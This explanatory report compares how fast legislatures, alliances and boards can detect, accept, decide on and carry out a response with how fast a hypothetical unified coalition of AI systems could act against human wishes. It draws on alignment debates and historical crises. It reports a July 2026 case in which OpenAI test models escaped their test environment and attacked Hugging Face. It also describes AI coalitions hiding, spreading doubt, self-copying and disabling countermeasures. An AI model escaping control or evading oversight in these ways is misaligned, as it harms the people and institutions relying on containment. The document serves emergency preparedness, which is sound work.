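# How fast human institutions can decide and act compared with a unified group of AI systems

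## What is being compared, and the four stages of a response

One question in AI safety and emergency planning is whether human institutions can decide and act as fast as a group of AI systems. It concerns a crisis in which AI systems act together against human wishes, and governments, international bodies and companies have to stop them before it is too late.

This report compares human institutions with a unified AI coalition. The institutions are legislatures, alliances, international organisations and company boards, which take anywhere from hours to years to reach a decision and carry it out. Most of them cannot act until several people or offices agree. A unified AI coalition is a group of many AI systems, either copies of one model or different models, that pursue a common plan against human wishes. Such a coalition is so far hypothetical. The worry is that it could agree on a plan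 much faster than a parliament or a board, because copies of one model start with the same knowledge and probably similar goals.

The closest thing to a real case happened in July 2026, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers described the incident as the first real instance of AI systems escaping their developers' control, and many called it a "warning shot".

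### The strategy-stealing assumption

Much of the earlier theoretical debate goes back to a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had offered an argument for hoping that people would then keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. If people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each group ends up with as much influence as the AI, and people together hold 99 per cent.

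The argument depends on the "if", which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, an equally large group of people could do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence whose use they can decide later.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory proof that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win in a two-player game where both sides have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and follow that same strategy from there. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. In Christiano's version, as in the proof, the claim is only that an equally good strategy exists, so nobody has to watch the AI and imitate it.

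Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, of which the ninth, short-term unity and coordination, is relevant here. AI systems may have goals that are easier to write down and reason about than human values, which could let several of them agree on an explicit compromise and work as one very efficient coalition. The people who hold the other 99 per cent might be unable to form 99 equally efficient coalitions, and the symmetry would break.

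Christiano thought this manageable because the damage cannot exceed the efficiency a large coalition gains over a looser one, and because people have passable ways of pooling their efforts even when they disagree about goals. They can divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly and argue later about how to use them. They can hold lotteries that concentrate influence, let members vote to overrule certain uses of common resources, or give some authority to parties they all trust. Christiano added that such arrangements work much better among people who want similar things and expect decent behaviour from one another.

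Lotteries and voting rules seem reasonable ways to settle how the future should be shared, but they help much less with speed, because people have to design them and get everyone to agree to them first. A group that could work out a fair division of the future over twenty years might still fail to agree on anything within a few days.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, doubts the assumption more broadly and thinks Christiano's own list of failures shows it to be more or less entirely false. He does accept that if people and their aligned AI systems could match every strategy open to the unaligned ones, a half share of resources now would mean a half share of the future. But an unaligned AI can start wars, pandemics or food shortages to weaken people, and people cannot usefully do the same in return. Developers may have to weaken their own systems to make them safe, for instance by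 keeping a human in the loop. While the AI carries out a coherent plan, people may be bickering, bound by laws, customs and taboos, and unsure what they are trying to do.

Wei Dai raised a related objection in the comments on Christiano's post. People make mistakes about their own interests, such as failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy that an adviser proposes. An AI that defers to its users inherits those mistakes, which an unaligned AI avoids. Christiano replied that the user need not give narrow orders and could ask the AI to acquire influence for later use. That helps only if the user then lets the AI act without stopping to check its plan, because each check takes some time and an unaligned AI doesn't have to wait for one.

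Byrnes and Christiano reach different conclusions, but they largely agree on the ways the assumption can fail. They disagree about how much those failures matter in total. Christiano also explained in the comments that the assumption was meant as a premise for the sake of argument, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

Christiano could also reply, without relying on symmetry, that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. If people hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI coalition holds 1 per cent, people can cut off the coalition's electricity, seize its computers and block its accounts, even if they are less clever and less united than it is.

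This seems the stronger of Christiano's two answers, but it requires the majority to stop the coalition while the coalition is still a minority. To do so, the majority must notice that the coalition exists, believe that it is dangerous, agree on what to do, and do it. A coalition that expects opposition has a strong reason to hide for as long as it can, and if the majority acts a month too late, it may no longer be a majority.

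### The four stages and the window

Those four requirements correspond to the four stages of a response. Detection lasts until a person or a monitoring system records a sign of the threat. Acceptance lasts until those in charge believe it. Decision lasts until they choose an action, and it includes whatever deliberation they allow themselves: comparing options, hearing objections, checking evidence. Execution lasts until the action takes effect. The response time, T, is the sum of the four:

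T = detection + acceptance + decision + execution

The clock starts at the first detectable sign, whether or not anybody notices it, and stops when countermeasures take effect.

Planners for AI emergencies already use similar divisions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, response and recovery, similar to the sequence that the US standards institute NIST recommends for computer-security incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses detection, escalation and containment. Neither scheme has a separate stage for belief. Verification comes closest, but a minister can still doubt a sign days after an engineer has verified it, and that doubt delays the response.

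T excludes recovery, because by then people have either acted in time or failed to. Execution, and therefore T, ends at containment, provided that containment holds. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which halts the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and warns that lifting containment too early lets the incident start again. For instance, a contained system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

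The July 2026 incident shows the early stages taking up time. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relays a Reuters report that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI detected it. Acceptance then came in two steps. Nobody denied the break-in, but OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the episode mainly as a security problem, and only later recognised that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A break-in calls for patches and new passwords, whereas a misaligned model calls for restrictions on the model, so people who misidentify the threat may quickly choose the wrong remedy.

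The window is the time during which a response can still change the outcome. It is measured from the first detectable sign, as T is, so people respond too late if T is longer than the window.

That comparison does not include the time the AI side takes to decide. If a coalition agrees on a plan in one second but then needs three months to gather money and computers in plain view, people have about three months to respond. If a coalition plans for a year without giving any sign and then needs an hour to carry out the plan, people have an hour, even though this coalition took far longer to decide. Fast coordination among AI systems is dangerous to the extent that it shortens the window, or helps the coalition lengthen T by hiding, spreading doubt, or disabling the means of response. If the coalition passes the point of no return before giving any detectable sign, there is no window, and no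 institution can respond in time.

The window for responding probably closes gradually. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a five-level scale of warning signs. At level 2 the signs are isolated incidents in deployed systems, and at level 3 they form a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. An institution that waits for measurable harm before believing the warnings therefore has only level 4 in which to decide and act.

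People can also widen the window for responding in advance. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible, and argues that hardening physical and digital infrastructure can make it possible in some cases where it otherwise would not be. Gruetzemacher concedes in the same paper that some losses of control could happen faster than human decision cycles. Speeding up a committee's decisions would not help in those cases.

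An invented example shows why it matters which stage an institution speeds up. Suppose AI agents begin copying themselves onto rented computers in several countries, and after 72 hours there are too many copies to remove. A cloud company's monitoring software logs the odd traffic after 6 hours. Officials spend the next 60 hours suspecting a billing error, then a criminal gang. Once they believe the warning, they take 10 hours to agree on a shutdown, and the shutdown takes another 8 hours.

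| Stage | As it happened (hours) | Decision time halved | Acceptance time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Acceptance | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Decision | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Execution | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| T | 84 | 79 | 54 |

The officials take 84 hours and miss the window by 12. Halving the decision stage would save 5 hours, about 6 per cent, and they would still miss it. Even an instant decision would leave T at 74 hours, two hours too long. Halving the acceptance stage would bring T down to 54 hours, 18 hours inside the window. In general, the fraction of T saved equals the fraction cut from a stage multiplied by that stage's share of T. The decision stage was 12 per cent of T here, so no reform of the decision procedure could have saved more than that.

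The advice would be different if officials had believed the warning within an hour and then needed 60 hours to get every veto player (a person or body whose agreement is necessary) to consent. In that case, the decision stage would have been the one to focus on. Finding out which pattern is typical requires looking at the historical record.

Real crises are also messier than the formula. Stages can overlap, as when engineers prepare a shutdown while their superiors are still arguing, and then T is shorter than the sum of the stages. Stages can also repeat if the chosen action fails. Acceptance and decision are the hardest stages to separate, because an official who privately doubts the threat may publicly ask for more discussion of the options. If that official would have agreed at once when convinced that the danger was real, the delay counts as acceptance, even if the minutes record a discussion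 of options.

### Crisis response and the pace of regulation

Complaints that government is too slow for AI usually compare lawmaking with the pace at which the technology improves, not with how fast AI systems can decide and act. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Its example is a rule that imposes risk-management duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computation when the model answers, which such a threshold does not count.

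Governments face a similar complaint about how slowly they adopt AI. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also discusses what some strategists call a "democracy speed gap" between democracies and authoritarian states.

Neither delay is a response time as defined here, because no single sign of danger marks its start and there is usually no fixed moment after which action is useless. The harm from regulating late builds up gradually, and lawmakers can often amend a regulation. Regulators do face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Officials in a crisis face the same choice, but they may have only an afternoon to make it and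 cannot commission another study.

The years that a legislature spends on an AI statute are poor evidence of how it would act in an emergency, when it may pass a bill in days. Ordinary legislation can still speed up an emergency response by settling in advance who must report what, and to whom. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and they recommend that governments consider making AI companies report risks and potential incidents. Such a law might take three years to pass and then shorten detection by a week in a crisis.

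## Why groups take time to decide, and what the time buys

People spend part of the decision stage working out what to do and the rest getting enough other people to agree to it.

### Where the time goes

A proposal first has to get onto somebody's agenda. In *Television and Radio Interview* (American Presidency Project, December 1962), President John F. Kennedy complained that papers stay on desks too long and said he still phoned the State Department himself to hurry them along. Some bodies can keep a proposal off the agenda for good. Kennedy expected an unfavourable change to the House Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor, to stop every controversial bill.

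Groups also take time to gather information and draft plans. When Kennedy's advisers met on 20 October 1962 to choose a response to Soviet missiles in Cuba, American aircraft had flown nine high-altitude missions over the island in under a week, and analysts had not finished processing the film. Drafting caused less delay because it went on while people were still arguing. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record that Kennedy had two rival written plans in front of him and that military planners were preparing for every option.

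Bargaining usually takes longer. After Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave Kennedy a memorandum in Vienna, the State Department needed many weeks to agree on a reply with the British, French and German governments. Voting takes minutes, but a bill may need many votes. Kennedy described a bill going through a House subcommittee, the full committee, the Rules Committee and the House floor. It then goes through another subcommittee and committee in the Senate, where a determined minority can talk indefinitely, and finally to a conference between the two chambers.

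Ratification adds a final delay, because a parliament or a set of governments has to confirm what its negotiators agreed to. Delegates who cannot commit their governments cause a similar delay earlier. In October 1962, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought members of the Organization of American States might need two or three days just to get instructions from home.

### Veto players

Some institutions can change course much more easily than others. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, explains this by counting veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. In Greece, only parliament has to agree to a new law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president. Each party in a stable governing coalition also counts as a veto player.

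The number of veto players matters, and so does the distance between their views. Suppose every member of a committee must agree on a level of spending that now stands at 50, and each member prefers whichever figure is closer to their ideal. A member whose ideal is 60 will accept anything between 50 and 70, and a member whose ideal is 80 will accept anything between 50 and 110, so the two can agree on any figure from 50 to 70. Adding a third member with an ideal of 70 changes nothing, because that member already accepts this whole range. But a third member with an ideal of 52 cuts the range to between 50 and 54, and one with an ideal of 40 blocks every increase.

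Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every veto player would accept the "winset" of the status quo. The veto player at 70 is what he calls "absorbed", because adding that player doesn't shrink the set. Counting vetoes therefore exaggerates the difficulty of change when the people holding them think alike.

The theory is about how far policy can move and doesn't predict how long a decision will take. Still, a small winset probably means a longer search for something everyone can accept. The theory may also explain why legislatures can move so much faster in an emergency. If a disaster pushes the status quo in the example from 50 down to 10, the member with an ideal of 40, who blocked everything before, will now accept any figure up to 70. This only works if every veto player believes that things have got worse, because a minister who doubts the warning still thinks the status quo is 50.

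Groups sometimes speed up decisions by removing vetoes. Tsebelis's example is the Single European Act of 1987. Until then, every government in the European Council of Ministers had a veto in practice. The Act introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. The new rule may explain only part of this, since governments willing to give up their vetoes presumably wanted a single market anyway. Organisations can also add vetoes without meaning to. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests, but does not test, that extra layers of AI oversight scatter authority inside a company and slow escalation.

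### The price of unanimity

Vetoes survive because they protect the people who hold them. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed that protection against the cost of reaching agreement in their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib), they consider a person choosing a voting rule for a group of N members. The rule fixes K, the number who must consent before the group acts, and the person wants the K that minimises

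total cost(K) = external cost(K) + decision cost(K)

External cost is the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against that person's interests. It is highest when any single member can order action in the group's name. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can have their street repaired at public expense, so the town spends far too much on streets. External cost falls as more members must agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity because every member can then veto a decision that would harm them.

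Decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with K, the number of members who must agree, slowly at first and then steeply. If seven members out of ten must agree and one of them makes exorbitant demands, the other six can turn to one of the remaining three. If all ten must agree, nobody is replaceable, and each can hold out for most of the gain. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock explain why rational people waste time haggling. Even when everybody would gain from a deal, each person hides how much they want it in the hope of a bigger share. Afterwards they can all see that they would have done better to reach the same deal without haggling.

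Dictatorship is the best rule if the only goal is to minimize the time and effort spent reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock see some truth in the idea that dictatorships are more efficient, but they object that a dictator may do things that harm everyone else. They also doubt that one rule suits every purpose. People may insist on near unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, but require far fewer people to agree on ordinary public services.

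Buchanan and Tullock counted the costs to the people bargaining. In a crisis, delay also harms other people because it uses up the time left to act. This makes the decision-cost curve steeper and favours a smaller K, the number of members who must agree. But emergency measures can also be unusually harmful to the members who are outvoted, which favours a larger K. If an alliance votes to switch off data centres, for example, the outvoted country may be the one whose hospitals depend on them. An emergency therefore does not automatically justify a looser rule.

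### A model of waiting for answers

The voting rule affects speed even when nobody bargains. Suppose n members receive the same question at the same moment and all will eventually say yes. Suppose also that each replies independently after an exponentially distributed delay with mean m, which means that a member who has not yet replied is as likely to reply in the next hour as they were in any earlier hour.

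While n members have still to answer, the first reply takes m/n on average. Then n − 1 members remain, and the next reply takes a further m/(n − 1). This continues down to the last member, who takes m. The average wait for everybody is therefore

m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The average wait for the first k replies is m(1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)). With 32 members and a mean delay of one day, the results are:

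| Consents needed, out of 32 | Average wait in days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 17 (majority) | 0.74 |
| 22 (two-thirds) | 1.13 |
| 28 | 1.98 |
| 32 (unanimity) | 4.06 |

Unanimity takes about five and a half times as long as a majority, and more than half of that time is spent waiting for the last four members. Enlarging the group has less effect on the time. With 64 members, unanimity would take about 4.7 days.

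One slow member can greatly delay a unanimous decision, though. If 31 members take one day on average and the other takes ten, unanimity takes more than ten days on average, while a majority still takes less than 0.8 days. Asking everyone at once also saves time. If each member takes a day on average but has to wait for the previous one to sign, as when a paper passes from desk to desk, 32 signatures take an average of 32 days.

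The model leaves out most of what makes real negotiations slow, including bargaining and requests for changes, so its figure of 4.1 days is best understood as the time needed to collect 32 signatures on something that nobody disputes. If one member's amendment sends the text back to all the others, the wait starts again, and three rounds take about 12 days. A small country may also hold its answer until a powerful ally has answered, and if every member waits for another, nobody answers. Some organisations treat silence as agreement, which removes the wait for the slowest member.

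### What voting and discussion add

Consulting more people can also make a decision more accurate. The classic argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

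If votes are like independent tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, a wrong majority becomes less likely as the number of voters grows. For a group of n voters who are each right with probability p, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) over every j greater than n/2, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time with three voters, 79 per cent with 15 and 98 per cent with 101.

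The weak point is the assumption that people judge independently. A secret ballot does not guarantee this, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. People who have never spoken may have read the same report or learned the same methods, and then they tend to be wrong on the same occasions. If 15 officials all rely on one intelligence report and read it in the same way, they are all right or all wrong, so the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single official. Copies of one AI model may also be right or wrong together nearly every time.

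Most groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose the evidence is sound three times out of four and misleading the rest of the time. Each of the 15 voters is right 70 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 30 per cent when it is misleading, which is 60 per cent overall. A majority of the 15 is right 95 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound but only 5 per cent when it is misleading, which is 72.5 per cent overall. Adding voters cannot raise this above 75 per cent. Dietrich and Spiekermann reach the same conclusion more generally, finding that a very large group is only about as reliable as its evidence.

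Condorcet's voters could all vote within the hour because they never talk to one another, so his model doesn't explain what groups gain by deliberating. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe that gain as sharing sources: each member learns what the others know and how they reason. Diverse groups benefit more, because members who already know the same things and think the same way have little to learn from one another.

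Sharing information also makes members' views more alike, so they lose some of the independence that made it useful to count their votes. Whether the group becomes more accurate depends on what members share. If one official knows that the report is a forgery, ten minutes of discussion can correct the others' mistake, which no number of extra votes could do. But if the others defer to a confident official who is wrong, the group is no more accurate than that official. On this account, time is better spent finding new sources and checking the ones everybody relies on than holding another meeting of people who have already heard each other's views.

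The theorem also takes the two options as given. In a crisis, people may still be working out what the options are.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On the morning of 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He met his advisers at 11:45, and the JFK Library's transcript shows that much of the talk was about bombing. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said that the air force could strike within days, or within hours if absolutely essential. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to attack without warning. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought a quick strike was less likely to provoke the Soviet Union than a slow public build-up. The group discussed a naval blockade mainly as an addition to the bombing. Towards the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do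 number one," meaning a strike on the missiles. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked whether that ruled out a political approach, and the advisers left to work on both.

Two days later most of them had changed their minds. In a recording from the night of 18 October, included in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*, Kennedy noted that opinion had switched during the day from a first strike to a blockade, which the navy could tighten if necessary. According to the History News Network, he met the Joint Chiefs on 19 October to tell them his decision rather than consult them.

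The minutes of the next day's meeting suggest the matter was less settled than that. Bundy, Taylor and the Joint Chiefs still supported an air strike. McNamara replied that the planned 800 sorties would kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, suggested starting with a blockade and bombing later if the Soviets kept building. By the end of the meeting the president was ready to go ahead with the blockade while preparing for a strike. Rusk asked him to wait until Monday to leave time to consult allies.

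Kennedy believed the delay had helped. Two months later he told interviewers that about 15 people had argued over the choice for five or six days and had frequently changed their views. He doubted that they would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if they had needed to act in the first 24 hours. He also recalled that several members of Congress, who heard the evidence only on the Monday, had suggested a different course. He thought five days of discussion would probably have changed their minds. A leader who needs the consent of people who were not in the discussions may therefore have to repeat the argument with them.

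The days of debate made an air strike riskier. At the first meeting McNamara insisted that any strike must come before the missiles became operational, since the Soviets might fire the ones that survived. By 20 October that deadline had passed. Sixteen missiles were operational and could be fired about 18 hours after an order, and Kennedy expected some fifty by mid-December. Secrecy, which McNamara had expected to last about a week, was also running out.

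Kennedy was judging his own success, and nobody knows what would have followed an air strike. But the records show that the advisers learned something relevant between Tuesday and Saturday. On Tuesday the military hoped to destroy the vast majority of the missiles in the first strike. By Saturday McNamara expected it to destroy two-thirds at best. Over the same days the blockade, first considered as an addition to bombing, became a first step that left bombing available. The military had drawn up plans for a blockade, an air strike and an invasion before the crisis began, so the advisers could spend their time comparing the options.

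### The Bay of Pigs

In 1961 Kennedy and several of the same advisers had taken much longer over a decision and chosen badly. The CIA wanted to land about a thousand Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume X* traces the debate from the first briefings in late January, through repeated White House reviews, to the landing at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April. The exiles ran short of ammunition on the first day and surrendered on 19 April, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961). Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, wrote afterwards that Kennedy had misjudged the plan despite "week after week of conferences".

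The officials spent much of those weeks reworking one plan to hide the American role. The *Memorandum for the Record* (1961) of a meeting between Kennedy and the official inquiry notes that the government had not formally reviewed the need for a paramilitary operation since March 1960. When Kennedy rejected the original landing site on 11 March as too openly American, the CIA produced a new plan in four days. A participant testified that at this stage there were "only concepts" and no time to develop a proper plan, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. Although the discussions lasted nearly three months, officials had barely a month to scrutinize the version that the exiles carried out.

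The officials also failed to use information they had been given. Kennedy had found the original plan easier to accept because the exiles could retreat into the nearby mountains and fight as guerrillas if they were losing. The new site took that option away. Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the CIA, told Kennedy on 29 March that the force would have to withdraw by sea if the landing failed. Yet the inquiry found that belief in a guerrilla fallback greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials when they approved the operation.

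Kennedy later described the executive branch's advice to him in 1961 as unanimous and wrong. Rusk had argued for delay in February, but by April the decision depended heavily on the confidence of the CIA officials in charge of the Bay of Pigs operation, and more meetings with them could not correct an error they all shared. In October 1962, by contrast, two groups of advisers drew up competing plans and attacked each other's in front of the president.

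Kennedy's advisers compared more real alternatives in five days in 1962 than they had in almost three months in 1961, which shows that the number of weeks a group spends is a poor measure of how much it deliberates. With rival teams in place from the first morning, they might have needed fewer than five days. Two episodes cannot show how long a group ought to deliberate, however, and the failure of 1961 may have made the same people more careful in 1962.

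## Decision times of legislatures and company boards

Legislatures record when they receive a proposal and when they adopt it, so it is fairly easy to work out how long they take. But this measure leaves out the time between the first sign of a problem and the formal proposal, which may be months or years. It also leaves out the time between the law's passage and any actual change, which may be long.

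### Routine laws

In the European Union's ordinary procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to agree on the text. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws completed in the 2019–2024 term. They took 20 months on average from the Commission's proposal to signature. Parliament and Council agreed on 355 of them at first reading, after an average of 17 months. The other 60 went to a second reading and took 39 months on average. For the previous term, the European Parliamentary Research Service gives averages of 18 months for laws agreed at first reading and 39 months for those that went to a second.

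The 22 extra months were not due to the extra reading alone. According to the European Parliament's report on the first half of the term, many of the slower files dated from before the 2019 elections, which interrupted work for about six months, and many depended on a deal over the EU's seven-year budget.

These averages also leave out every proposal that has not become law. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the term, and about 120 were still unfinished when it ended. One of the unfinished proposals, on coordinating social security benefits, dates from 2016. Negotiators reached provisional agreements on it in 2019 and 2021, but the member governments rejected both.

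The EU's AI Act took longer than most EU laws. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June 2024, almost 38 months later, even though they agreed on it at first reading, the earliest stage at which they can adopt a law.

American and British figures are hard to compare with these because unfinished bills expire. In the United States they expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so no federal law can take more than two years by this measure, however long its supporters have been trying. The Dodd–Frank Act, which rewrote American financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, took seven and a half months from its introduction in December 2009 to the president's signature, which came 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

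British bills normally lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, which lasts about a year, unless Parliament votes to carry them over. Parliament carried over the Online Safety Bill, which took 19 months to pass after its introduction on 17 March 2022. Online platforms' first duties to tackle illegal content began on 17 March 2025, three years after the bill's introduction and about 17 months after it passed.

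### The European Parliament's urgent procedure

The European Parliament can also vote to treat a proposal as urgent and may then finish with it in the same plenary session. It used this procedure for 61 of the 415 laws, mostly in response to the pandemic, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. These laws took 1.7 months on average, compared with 20 months for other laws agreed at first reading.

That is about twelve times as fast, but the urgent procedure probably doesn't account for all of the difference. The European Parliament describes the urgent proposals as narrow, often temporary responses to crises that all sides agreed were urgent. For 55 of the 61, Parliament and the Council did not need their usual three-way negotiations with the Commission. When they had to negotiate, they took longer. On 3 May 2023, the Commission proposed a law to speed up ammunition production, and the institutions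 signed it 78 days later, after two rounds of talks. By contrast, a capital increase for the European Investment Fund, which Parliament passed unamended by 652 votes to 30, took 37 days without the urgent procedure.

The pandemic doesn't seem to have made the EU faster at ordinary legislation. Laws agreed at first reading by the end of 2021 took 12 months on average, compared with 16 months five years earlier, but the average was still 16 months without the urgent files. Negotiations between the institutions stopped in mid-March 2020 and resumed only slowly by mid-May.

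Parliament saved some of this time by deliberating less. Committees often appointed no one to lead work on an urgent proposal, and many members complained that the urgent procedure weakened their scrutiny. In 2024 Parliament changed its rules so that the Commission and Council must justify each request for urgency in detail and plenary debates normally start from a committee report.

### South Korea's vote against martial law

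South Korea's National Assembly took less than three hours to reject martial law in December 2024. *South Korea's Political Turmoil* (Hong, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the night from the posting times of Yonhap news agency reports, so the events may have happened a few minutes earlier.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:25 on 3 December. The leader of his party publicly opposed him at 22:49, and the opposition leader called people to the Assembly at 22:56. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, also arrived at 22:56, found police vehicles blocking the gate and climbed over the wall, according to his office, quoted in The Korea Daily's *Fence-hopping Assembly speaker springs into action after declaration of martial law*. At 23:25 the martial law commander banned all activity by the Assembly. Soldiers entered the grounds at 00:07 and broke into the main building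 at 00:45. The Assembly convened at 00:49 and voted 190 to 0 at 01:01 to demand an end to martial law.

The Assembly voted 2 hours and 36 minutes after the president declared martial law, and only 12 minutes after the sitting began. Most of the time was spent getting members into the room. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it (The Korea Times, 2025). The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 votes were enough, and the motion could pass with 110 members missing. If the rule had required every member's vote, the police could have blocked the motion by keeping one member outside.

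Detection and acceptance took almost no time because the president had announced the threat himself. Members also had little to discuss, since the constitution had already settled what they could demand and how many votes they needed, and they only had to answer yes or no. Even so, To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* describes some members shouting at the speaker to hurry because the soldiers were coming, while he urged patience.

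They were right to worry, because the Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told an army commander to break down the doors and drag the members out before enough of them had gathered to vote. According to the translated verdict in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

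Martial law remained in force after the vote until the cabinet acted. The Assembly's demand reached the defence ministry at 02:16. Yoon announced at 04:28 that he would comply once his cabinet had met, and at 05:03 Yonhap reported that the cabinet had rescinded the decree. The whole response took 6 hours and 38 minutes, including about four hours after the vote. Troops had started to leave the Assembly before Yoon gave in, so the response had some effect before the decree ended.

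The Assembly took longer to deal with Yoon himself. Its first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December, when his party boycotted the vote. A second vote succeeded on 14 December, and Yoon lost his powers within two and a half hours. The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove him permanently. It took 111 days, holding eleven hearings and examining 16 witnesses, according to Eungi Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. South Korea could wait for a careful judgment because Yoon was already suspended and the court could still reverse the suspension.

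### The UK's Coronavirus Act

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on Thursday 19 March 2020. The House of Commons completed all its stages the following Monday, and the House of Lords began work on it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the Lords finished their remaining stages under suspended rules and the bill became law, according to UK Parliament's *Lords examines emergency Covid-19 legislation* (2020). That was six days after the bill's introduction and 54 days after health officials confirmed the first British cases on 31 January.

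Six days is remarkably fast for a bill with 102 clauses and 29 schedules. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Coronavirus Bill* (2020) notes that earlier fast-tracked bills had only a handful of clauses. Officials had a head start because they had been working for several years on a draft law for an influenza pandemic.

The committee accepted that the emergency justified fast-tracking, but warned that it leaves less time for amendments and outside advice and can produce poor laws. Another Lords committee said that in normal times it would have criticised the bill's broad powers much more strongly. Parliament partly compensated by planning to review the Act later. The government had proposed that it last two years, and after talks with the opposition agreed that the Commons would vote every six months on whether to keep it.

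The Act's date is also a poor guide to when Britain acted. Some of its powers did not take effect immediately, and ministers could suspend others and reactivate them later. The lockdown did not depend on the Act. The prime minister announced it on 23 March, and three days later ministers made it legally binding in England under a public health law from 1984.

### The American bank rescue of 2008

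Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill that would let the department spend up to $700 billion on banks' troubled assets. Treasury officials had sketched out a bank rescue in April, under the name "Break the Glass", so they already had some idea of the options.

In September 2008, congressional leaders spent nine days negotiating over the Treasury's draft of the bank rescue bill and adding oversight. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell by about 7 per cent that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and President George W. Bush signed it that afternoon, 13 days after the Treasury sent its draft.

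The bill gained 58 votes in the House in four days. The fall in share prices may have convinced some members that doing nothing was worse than they had thought. But the Senate had also added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, so it is hard to tell how much each affected the vote.

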